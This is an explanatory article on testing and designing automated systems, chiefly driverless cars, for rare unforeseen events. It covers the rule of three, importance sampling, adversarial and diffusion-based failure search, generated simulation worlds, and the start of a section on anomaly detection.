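# Handling rare, unforeseen events with little data: simulation, anomaly detection and fallback modes

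## Rare events, few data and sparse feedback

Developers build most modern automated systems, including driverless cars, by fitting a model to many examples and then testing it on more examples of the same kind. This method works well for common events. It works much less well for events such as a horse loose on a motorway or a sensor fault that no engineer has seen before, because these appear in the examples a handful of times or never. When one does occur, the operator may also learn very little about how well the system coped. Developers therefore have to decide what to build into a system, or around it, so that it performs tolerably well in situations they could not show it in advance.

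### What people mean by a black swan

Such an event is usually called a black swan, a term whose present sense comes from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007), he gives the event three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people concoct explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War and the market crash of 1987, but a black swan can also be positive, like the spread of the Internet.

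Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb notes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. He regards the search for an "objective" black swan as the worst misreading of his work. For an automated system, the relevant observer is the team that listed the hazards, so an event that is a black swan for one manufacturer may be a routine test case for another.

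Everyday usage is looser than this. Some commentators called the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan and others called it a grey one, while Taleb himself called it white because he considered a global pandemic certain to happen sooner or later. People use the term for at least three situations that need different treatment.

The easiest rare events to handle are known ones with a known low rate. About 32,700 people died on US roads in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Insurers can price this risk even though nobody can predict where the next fatal crash will happen.

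A grey swan is an event that people know is possible but think unlikely, and whose rate they cannot estimate reliably. Taleb's *Glossary* to the same book gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples of the "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", which one can partly take into account but cannot calculate precisely. Extreme value theory is an attempt to do somewhat better by extrapolating from the largest events on record to larger ones. The loose horse is also a grey swan. Any engineer can think of it and even stage it in a simulator, but an estimate of how often a particular fleet will meet one at night would be close to a guess.

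Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, reserve the term "black swan" for events that nobody has thought of, which is Taleb's strict sense. They separate knowable from unknowable events, describe black swans as "unknown unknowns", and conclude that nobody can prevent new ones, so policy should aim at resilience. Their subject is the financial system, but the same reasoning applies to engineering, because an engineer cannot write a test for a hazard that nobody has foreseen.

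Knight (1921) drew a similar distinction in economics in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from statistics of past cases, and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot measure, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. In his terms, the national road-death rate is a risk, while grey swans and unlisted events fall under uncertainty.

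Events with unknown probabilities and events nobody can imagine may not belong under the same heading. Decision theorists have methods for acting without probabilities, such as the maximin rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin requires a complete list of outcomes. For this reason, Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018) argue in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* that events nobody can imagine involve a stronger uncertainty than Knight's, since no decision rule can take them into account.

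They also offer a proof that such events must occur, based on two axioms. The first is that some event occurs that is so large nobody can imagine a larger one. The second is that for every event that occurs, a larger one also occurs. Together, the axioms do imply that an unimaginable event occurs. But the proof depends mostly on the second axiom, which requires an endless series of ever larger events, and it is hard to see why that would hold for a delivery robot. The distinction between an unknown rate and an incomplete list is still useful to a reader who rejects the proof.

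### How quickly the data run out

Unforeseen events can be fairly common even when each kind is very rare. Suppose a particular hazard occurs on average once every 100 million miles, and a developer has logged 10 million miles. There is about a 90% chance that the log contains no example of it. If there are a thousand different hazards, each equally rare, the fleet will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average, and it will usually be one that the log does not contain.

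The same scarcity makes safety hard to demonstrate. A clean record shows something, and statisticians can work out how much. Let each trial (a mile driven, say, or a surgical operation) fail with probability p, and let the trials be independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n.

How large could p be before such a record became implausible? If "implausible" means a probability below 5%, the limit lies where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

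p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the upper bound on the rate of that side effect is about 1 in 500. The 95% means that this procedure, used repeatedly, will set the bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

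The rule has served in medicine mainly as a warning. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* directed it at surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their series of endoscopic operations, and recalled a paper of 1983 by the statistician Hanley under the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put the same question to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how many miles a fleet would have to cover without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate no worse than that of US drivers. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A larger fleet gets there sooner, of course, but the number of miles stays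 where it is. (At the 2024 US rate of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles it would be 250 million.)

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The proof takes longer for safer cars. Injuries and ordinary crashes are frequent enough that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to bound their rates.

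Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a fatality rate about 200 times that of human drivers, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of whether the cars were safe or dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that conditions stay the same, and neither assumption is safe. A hundred cars running the same software through the same mild winter are not a hundred independent tests, because a situation that defeats one would probably defeat them all, and that situation may not have come up yet. Conditions also change, since a software update alters the system being tested and a move to a new city alters the roads. Strictly speaking, the count should restart after each change. Developers can reasonably reply that most of the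 old evidence still applies to the new version, but that is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the formula.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to the bound itself on Bayesian grounds. It argues that analysts should start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they already know, update it with the data and report the full resulting distribution. On this view, 95% bounds look prudent but can lead to bad decisions when used as inputs. For example, an engineer who enters 3/n for every hazard that has not yet occurred will rank the least tested hazard as the worst, whatever the physics suggests. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prefers the rule of three for side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, but the rule can overstate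 their frequency.

The Bayesian advice seems right for hazards that engineers understand. It helps less with events nobody has foreseen, because there is little information on which to base a prior. A sceptical regulator may also prefer a crude bound to a figure that depends on the developer's own opinion.

### Feedback that is partial or sporadic

All of this presumes that somebody notices each failure. In operation that is often untrue.

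Partial feedback shows only part of an action's result, or shows the result but not what the alternatives would have produced. A lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Precautions have the same problem. Taleb imagines a legislator who makes locked, bulletproof cockpit doors compulsory just before September 11, 2001. The attacks do not take place, airline staff resent the inconvenience, and nobody has any evidence that the measure achieved anything. Similarly, when an automated car stops for an unclear shape in the road, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept going.

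Sporadic feedback arrives only occasionally, such as after a check or an accident. The operator of a car fleet learns of a missed hazard only after an incident. If a car's software overlooks a cyclist who happens to keep clear, the operator receives the log of an uneventful trip.

People also tend to draw narrow lessons from a rare incident. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, a fortification France built along the route of the previous German invasion, which the German army went around in the next war. He writes that the French had learned from history, but with too much precision. A development team that adds last month's crash to its test suite risks the same mistake, although leaving the crash out would hardly be better.

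How strongly a lack of reported failures suggests safety depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed a failure. Treating the lack of reports as evidence by itself is what Taleb calls the round-trip fallacy, which confuses absence of evidence with evidence of absence. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% answer, the same result is much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

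The rule of three can be adjusted for undetected failures. If only a share d of failures is detected, each trial produces a visible failure with probability d × p, and the upper bound on the true rate p becomes 3/(d × n). If one failure in ten is detected, the bound is ten times as high. Road deaths rarely go unnoticed, so the bound for fatal crashes barely changes. For near misses, or for wrong answers that no user checks, d may be tiny and is usually unknown. When d is unknown, a record with no observed failures does not support any upper bound on the true rate.

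### Permitted conditions and familiar inputs

Developers avoid some surprises by restricting the conditions in which a system may run. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that they designed it to handle. A driverless taxi service might limit its cars to certain streets of one city and take them off the road when it snows. The safety argument for the system holds only within those limits.

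An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the model's training data, and a system can encounter one even within its permitted conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain of a car built for the European market, but a rare European sign lies inside it, so the car is supposed to handle it. If only a few training images contain that rare sign, however, the model may never have learned it.

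Hodge and colleagues add that the sign may have been in the training data and the model may still have failed to learn it, because the developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. In that case, more data of the same kind would not necessarily help.

In operation, a car can check much of its design domain directly, using a map, a rain sensor and the speedometer, but no comparable instrument shows whether the camera's input resembles the training data. Hodge and colleagues point out that some situations are too expensive or too dangerous to record, so developers cannot always fill gaps in the training data by collecting more examples. Developers can also infer little from daytime training images about how well a vision model will perform at night, even though the objects in front of the camera are the same.

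### Five responses

There are five main views on how to handle rare events with little data. Supporters of simulation want developers to generate rare events in large numbers, and to train and test the system on them before it encounters real ones. Supporters of detection prefer to give the system an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual the current situation is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Supporters of fallback modes want a system in trouble to switch to simpler, more restricted behaviour, which for a car may mean stopping in a safe place. Supporters of caution want reversible actions to take priority when the system is uncertain, and want it to request help from a person. Supporters of limiting exposure start from Taleb's claim that nobody can compute the probabilities of such events, and try to cap the harm a surprise could do, whatever its cause.

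## The case for simulating rare events in advance

A simulator can produce events that road testing does not. An engineer can put a horse on a virtual motorway at night and run the car's software against it ten thousand times, varying the fog, the speed and the direction in which the horse bolts, without hurting anyone. Pilots have practised engine failures in simulators for decades. Simulation also restores much of the feedback that is missing in operation. It records every failure, including those no passenger would have noticed, and developers can replay the same moment with a different action to learn what would have happened if the car had kept going.

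Waiting to record rare events on the road takes too long, even for the largest operators. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) reports that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven themselves nearly 200 million miles. A log of that length will probably contain no example of an event that occurs once in a billion miles.

Developers use simulated rare events for three purposes. To find and fix failures, they need only some examples that an engineer can examine. To estimate how often failures occur, they also need to know how likely each simulated event is in reality. To train a system, they need many examples, in proportions that do not skew its behavior. A simulator can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another.

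### The curse of rarity

More driving data improves training less than one might expect, because almost all driving is uneventful. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to how neural networks learn. For each training example, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which is the direction and amount by which the network's parameters should change, and then moves the parameters by the average over many examples. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average, but individually these gradients are not zero, so they act as noise. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the average is almost entirely noise.

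Let X be the gradient from one example. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the average:

μ₁ = (1/n) × Σ Xᵢ

μ₂ = (1/n) × Σ Xᵢ × 1_B(xᵢ)

Here 1_B equals 1 for a critical example and 0 for any other. Both estimates have the same expected value, since the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. If the typical size of a gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical, then

Var(μ₂) ≤ ρ × Var(μ₁),

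where ρ is the share of critical examples. With ρ at one in a million, ignoring the ordinary examples cuts the variance at least a millionfold. Liu and Feng defend the assumption about gradient size mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

The theorem addresses the noise but not the shortage of critical examples. A developer with ten critical examples among ten million still has only ten after discarding the rest, and simulation is the obvious way to get more.

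However, it is not obvious which examples to produce. According to Liu and Feng, the network needs near misses in which the car escaped as well as crashes, so that it learns from success as well as from penalties. Even in a crash, the network may learn nothing from the minutes before the danger appeared. They also mention two approaches that don't depend on collecting critical data. One is to build systems that can reason from ordinary driving to rare events, as people seem to do after fewer than 100 hours of lessons and practice. The other is to make dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that see around corners.

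### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but if a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully, accidents will be as rare in it as they are on real roads. A developer who simply drives around a virtual city will therefore mostly record uneventful trips.

The developer first has to decide what to measure. The 2018 paper *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* argues that nobody can verify that a car always behaves "correctly", because correctness has too many exceptions. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may well have done the right thing. The paper therefore estimates the probability that a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a trip, will fall below a threshold in normal traffic.

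Importance sampling estimates such a probability by making failures common and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x in normal conditions, and let 1_F(x) equal 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. The developer draws the disturbances from another density, q(x), under which failures happen often, and weights each failure by the ratio of its density under P to its density under q, so that a failure which q produces too often counts for less:

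p = E_P[1_F(x)] = E_q[1_F(x) × P(x)/q(x)].

The average of the weighted failures is an unbiased estimate of the true rate, provided that q can produce every failure that P can.

The saving can be very large. Suppose the disturbance is an error in a measured distance that follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the car crashes whenever the error exceeds 4.75. The probability of a crash is then p ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in a million.

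In plain simulation the developer draws n disturbances from this distribution and counts the crashes. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is very nearly 1/√(n × p). For a relative error of 10%, n × p must equal 100, so the developer has to wait for about a hundred crashes:

n ≈ 100/p ≈ 98 million runs.

Now let the developer draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4.75. About half of all runs crash. The weight of each crash is

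P(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x).

A crash at exactly 4.75 counts as about 1/79,000 of a crash, and one at 5.75 counts as about 1/9,000,000, because so large an error is much rarer in reality. The precision of the estimate depends on the average squared weight. Multiplying out the exponentials and completing the square gives

E_q[1_F × (P/q)²] = exp(4.75²) × Pr(Z > 9.5) ≈ (6.29 × 10⁹) × (1.05 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹²,

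where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing by p² ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻¹² gives 6.38, and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of a single run, 5.38. For a relative error of 10%,

n ≈ 5.38/0.1² ≈ 540 runs.

So 540 runs give the same precision as 98 million, a saving of roughly 180,000 times.

The result depends heavily on the choice of q. If the developer overshoots and centres the distribution at 9.5, the same formula gives about 34 million runs, and most of the advantage disappears. The developer might not notice the problem. In a batch of 540 such runs, nearly all would crash, but hardly any would land just above 4.75, where most real crashes occur, so the estimated rate would usually be far too low.

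In this example it is easy to see where to centre q. A realistic test may involve hundreds of disturbances, with one or more at every time step. The weight of a run is then the product of all their weights, so small mistakes in choosing q multiply. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. This is why most testing methods based on importance sampling had been limited to short scenes with few other road users. The correction also relies on P, so if the developer's model of everyday disturbances is wrong, the estimate will be wrong even if it is precise.

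### Two ways to search for crashes

When nobody knows which situations cause failures, an algorithm can search for them. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent controls disturbances, such as sensor noise, while the driving software reacts as it normally would.

At each time step of a run, the agent observes the simulated scene and chooses a disturbance a, which the simulator passes to the driving software. The agent receives log p(a) as its reward, where p(a) is the probability density of that disturbance. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total reward rises with the probability of the whole sequence. If the run ends without a crash, the agent receives a large penalty, which increases with the distance the vehicles kept from each other.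 Over many runs, the agent should therefore learn to choose the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a crash. The method does not require access to the inner workings of the driving software.

A search of this kind tends to keep finding the same crash, a problem known as mode collapse. If a pendulum can fall left or right, for instance, the agent may learn only to push it left. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method designed to find the full range of failures. It uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to data.

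The method begins with disturbances drawn at random from the normal distribution. The simulator runs each sequence and scores its robustness, for example as the smallest distance between the two vehicles, so lower scores mean more danger. The diffusion model then learns to generate sequences that match a given score. In the next round, the model generates sequences for scores between the current threshold and failure, and the algorithm simulates them and records their actual scores. It lowers the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 30% or 50% of the new batch fall below it, then retrains the model on the more dangerous sequences gathered so far. It repeats this until the threshold reaches failure.

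Delecki and colleagues tested diffusion-based sampling on five problems, including a simulated lunar lander and a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. To learn what the true failures looked like, they first ran plain simulations until they had 1,000 failures for each problem. The lander failed about once in 1.8 million runs, so this took 2 billion runs, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core. They then gave diffusion-based sampling 100,000 runs. After training, 67% of the sequences it generated made the lander fail, and they covered 88% of the true failures, meaning that a generated failure lay close to each of these. Adaptive stress testing had a higher failure rate, 91%, but covered only 3% of the true failures. On the F-16, diffusion-based sampling covered 98% of the true failures and adaptive stress testing covered 0.2%.

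Older methods can also miss failures. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the worst runs so far. In a driving test from *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few crashes of two kinds and too many of a third kind that was actually rare. Up to 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to collisions.

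### A test on a commercial truck

Almost all of this evidence came from simple academic driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to a commercial system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), and they describe this as the first such use. Most of the team works at Stanford University and the rest at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer that also supported the study.

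The main scenario was a highway cut-in, in which another vehicle merges into the truck's lane just ahead of it. The team added errors only to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position and left its planning software unchanged. The errors were normally distributed, with a spread that grew with distance. Along the road the standard deviation was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, and across the road it was 20 centimetres plus about 0.6%. Warner and colleagues treat these errors as the worst that a specification would permit; they did not measure them on a real sensor. They argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

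The team began with plain simulation. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard academic driver model, crashed in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, that puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on its crash rate in this scenario. They then trained each search method on 1,000 runs and evaluated it on 300 more.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the noise | Computing cost per collision |
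|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both methods found collisions that plain simulation had missed. The 94.6% figure measures how well the agent had learned to cause crashes, and is almost no guide to how often the truck would crash on a road. In a preliminary comparison of settings, changing the agent's learning rate alone cut the figure from 96% to 3%. A team that chose the wrong setting might have concluded that its planner could avoid nearly all collisions.

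The log-probabilities are more informative. Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely path to a crash, but the noise it used was far less probable than the noise found by diffusion-based sampling. The gap of about 1,380 in log-probability corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density over all the steps of a run. The comparison is loose because runs can end at different times, but Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion method's failures as about as likely as ordinary random noise. An engineer deciding what to fix would probably learn more from the diffusion method's nine collisions than from the stress-testing agent's 280 or so.

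Those 300 diffusion runs included nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. To avoid four of the collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which is beyond its physical limit. Warner and colleagues call these four unavoidable and attribute the other five to the planner. On average, the vehicles reached the 1.5-second warning level 2.24 seconds before impact, but the signal that braking could no longer help came only 0.23 seconds before.

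A list of several hundred crashes is not much use to engineers until someone sorts it. To do this, the team applied principal component analysis to the noise sequences from 300 crashes that adaptive stress testing had found. This statistical method looks for a few patterns that, added together in different amounts, reproduce most of the variation in a data set. The team then grouped the results with a clustering algorithm and converted the centre of each group back into a noise sequence. This gave three typical patterns, which they call "eigenfailures". Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The largest components tended to fall just before impact, so engineers can see which moments matter most. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it.

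The patterns also included an artifact of the search. To cause a crash, the noise had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but the agent first pushed it to the right for no useful reason. An engineer who mistook that movement for a property of the truck would look for a fault that does not exist. Three components explained only 40% of the variation, so the summary leaves out most of it.

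This is good evidence that simulation can find failures in a mature product, but it is narrower than the headline figures make it look, because it mostly concerns one manoeuvre and one kind of error. The trained agent caused a crash in all 200 runs when the team moved the cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, but that is a small change. Diffusion-based sampling also did much worse here than on Delecki and colleagues' test problems, where at least two-thirds of its samples were failures on the lander and the F-16. It had far fewer training runs this time, and a planner that fails less often gives it fewer failures to learn from. Warner and colleagues did not examine whether the same noise would cause a crash on a real road, or estimate a crash rate from their collisions.

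### Estimating a crash rate with hostile traffic

The best-known attempt at such an estimate is an older paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng, Sun, Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They used the other drivers as the disturbances.

They built simulated traffic from recordings of human driving, which gave them the normal probability P of each manoeuvre. In the test environment, the surrounding vehicles follow these probabilities almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability q that one of them makes a dangerous move. Each crash then counts with weight P/q, as in the example above.

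Feng and colleagues trained the network to find a good q, using a reward derived from the variance of the final estimate, so causing more crashes does not by itself increase the reward. When a crash occurs, the reward is minus the product of two weights of the form P/q. The penalty is therefore largest for crashes that q made too improbable, which are the ones that make the estimate unreliable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because of the curse of rarity, and the "dense" in the title refers to the remedy. For every moment of a run, the method calculates a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within, for example, the next second. It deletes the moments without danger and joins the rest together, so that the reward from a crash goes directly to the decisions that could have affected the outcome. Feng and colleagues first tried the method on the simpler task of causing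 as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. The filter removed 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full data made no progress.

The basic test of the crash rate was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives in normal simulated traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed, as did the rates for each type of crash and the distribution of impact speeds. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy roundabout modelled on one in Germany. The team also drove a real Lincoln sedan around two test tracks while the car's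 software reacted to virtual traffic.

In one variant, the network collected its training data with the same q that it was being trained to improve. It caused more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. Centring the normal distribution at 9.5 fails in the same way.

Feng and colleagues found agreement between two simulations that use the same model of human traffic. This shows that the faster method gives the same answer as the slower one, which is a considerable achievement. But if real drivers behave differently from the model in the seconds before a crash, both answers will be wrong.

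Dangerous scenarios designed against a stand-in for the system under test may miss the real system's weaknesses. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They train a neural network on the stand-in to predict which starting situations will lead to failure, and correct its predictions as results from the real system come in. With probability ε, they draw the next test from P, the distribution of ordinary situations. Otherwise, they choose a situation that the network predicts is dangerous. Any failure that can occur in normal conditions can therefore also occur in testing. This rule also limits the weights, because q is never less than ε times P. With ε at 0.1, no crash can have a weight above ten, so a single unexpected crash can't distort the estimate as badly.

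### Generated worlds

The methods described so far change where vehicles are, or the software's estimate of where they are. They do not show whether the software would recognise a horse in camera images. To test that, a simulator has to generate the images and update them in response to the car's actions.

Replaying a recorded drive does not meet this requirement. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded images still show the road from where the human was. Reconstruction instead turns the recording into a three-dimensional model of the scene. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, blurred blobs of colour, which a computer can use to draw the view from a new position. This works well close to the original route, but further away the images break up because they include surfaces the cameras never saw. The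 model also lacks anything that was absent during the recording, such as a horse on the road.

Generative world models learn from large collections of video how scenes look and change, then produce new images one step at a time. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from an extremely large and varied set of videos. This broader training strengthens the case for simulation, because a simulator trained only on a fleet's own logs would be missing the same events as the logs. Videos of elephants, floods and tornadoes are plentiful, though very few come from driverless taxis.

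Waymo then trained the model further to produce the output of its own sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. Changing what the car does lets them test, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead when it actually gave way. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a lion, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded street with furniture floating in it.

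The videos are impressive, but Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match reality. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the simulated elephant's lidar returns resemble a real elephant's. Waymo has also recalled its software despite driving billions of miles in simulation.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, has published much more about its own system. Basant, Kar and colleagues (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 2026) started from Cosmos, the company's general video model, and trained it further on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries in Europe, Asia and North America. For the later stages of training, they searched their archive for under-represented conditions, such as rare weather and construction zones, and gave them extra weight.

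OmniDreams receives an opening image, a text description of the weather and lighting, its own most recent frames, and a simple map that shows lane lines and a box for each road user. At every step, the driving software chooses a path and a separate program updates the positions on the map. OmniDreams then generates the next 8 or 16 frames, which go back to the driving software. With 16 frames at 30 frames per second, everyone's movements are fixed for about half a second at a time, which is a long time just before a collision.

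The boxes can cause errors when an engineer adds something unusual. If an animal appears in the opening image but has no box on the map, the two inputs contradict each other and the video develops errors. The team trained another version with some of the boxes for moving objects removed at random, so that it learned to predict an object's motion from the images alone. In the examples the team chose to show, inserted animals and oversized objects then moved plausibly.

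Basant and colleagues report several measures of fidelity, most of them averaged over 1,000 recorded clips held out of training. The first is Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistical features of generated and real videos. Lower values mean a closer match. The best version scored 24.8, but the decoder that makes the system fast enough for real-time use raises this to 45.4, so the published speed and the best published quality come from different configurations.

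The report also tested whether standard recognition software found cars and lane lines in the generated images where the map had put them. Lane detection scored 0.83 out of 1 and vehicle detection 0.40. These figures are hard to interpret because the report does not give the same software's scores on the real clips.

A simulation's quality falls the longer it runs. In another test, with a different reference set, the video distance (where higher is worse) rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds. The distance for that later interval was 409.2 before the team changed the training method.

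A simulator can look slightly wrong and still be useful if it leads developers to the right conclusions about their software. The team therefore tested four versions of driving software on 501 recorded scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec, NVIDIA's simulator based on reconstruction. Both simulators ranked the four versions in the same order by number of incidents. The team concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, but that seems too strong. Three of the four versions were the same program with four, two and one cameras, so the order was not hard to get right. The comparison also counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded route. This was sensible because reconstruction is most reliable there, but generated worlds are supposed to be most useful further away. Further from the route, the video distance rose steeply for NuRec and much less for OmniDreams,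 which supports the case for generation, though only on appearance.

None of these figures measures the rare events separately. The team's test set includes snow, railway crossings and accident scenes, but its tables report averages over all clips. The team provides only pictures for inserted animals and other unusual objects.

That may not matter much for finding failures. If the software fails to brake for a generated horse, an engineer can look at the images, decide whether they are convincing, and check the result another way, perhaps on a test track with a dummy. A false alarm wastes some time. But estimating a rate requires a probability for each scene, and neither Waymo nor NVIDIA attaches one to a generated scene, so there is no P(x) to put into the formula. A developer therefore learns nothing about the number of crashes per million miles from a thousand successful encounters with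 simulated elephants.

### Training on simulated events

Training is the most ambitious of the three uses. Someone who has skidded on a practice track will probably react better on ice, and developers hope a car's software can learn the same way from thousands of simulated emergencies. Waymo says its cars master complex situations in simulation long before they meet them on the road.

There is less published evidence for training on simulated rare events than for using simulation to find failures. Basant and colleagues turned OmniDreams into driving software and compared it with Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model about five times as large. In 574 recorded scenes, OmniDreams had a collision in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo, mostly because it had fewer rear collisions. This suggests that learning to predict video is good preparation for learning to drive. However, the software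 did not train on generated emergencies, and the scenes came from ordinary recordings. Basant and colleagues also cite earlier research in which synthetic driving data made with Cosmos improved perception and driving. Feng and colleagues expected their generated near misses to be useful for training, but left that for later work.

How often a rare event appears in the simulation matters here too. If a car's software is trained on simulated trips and one in ten includes a horse, the car may brake for shadows. Liu and Feng warn that software becomes too cautious if it overestimates how often other road users do something dangerous, and has accidents if it underestimates this. Developers can correct for the inflated frequency with the same weights as in importance sampling, but only if they know how often the event happens in reality, and for a horse on the motorway they have at best a rough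 guess.

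## The case for detecting unfamiliar situations

Simulation helps only with events that an engineer or a generator has produced in advance. Supporters of detection want a system that can also handle other events. For example, if a car's software detects that a horse on the road is unlike anything in its training data, it can slow the car without having been trained to recognize horses. To build such a detector, developers mainly need examples of ordinary driving, which they have in large numbers.

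Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that everyday environments vary so much that a robot will eventually get into situations it handles badly, however large and varied its training data. Designers may be unable to anticipate some of these failures. He concludes that developers should keep improving the learned model but also build monitors that run alongside it.

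An anomaly detector gives more unusual inputs higher scores, although some researchers reverse the sign. Much current research concerns "post-hoc" detectors, which engineers add to a finished model without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that this leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has before deployment.

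### How detectors score an input

The oldest scores for neural networks use the model's own confidence. An image classifier calculates a number called a logit for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k).

In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest class probability is low. A classifier that recognises a cat should give "cat" nearly all the probability, but it should spread the probability across several classes when shown a strange object. This method, called maximum softmax probability, is still the standard baseline.

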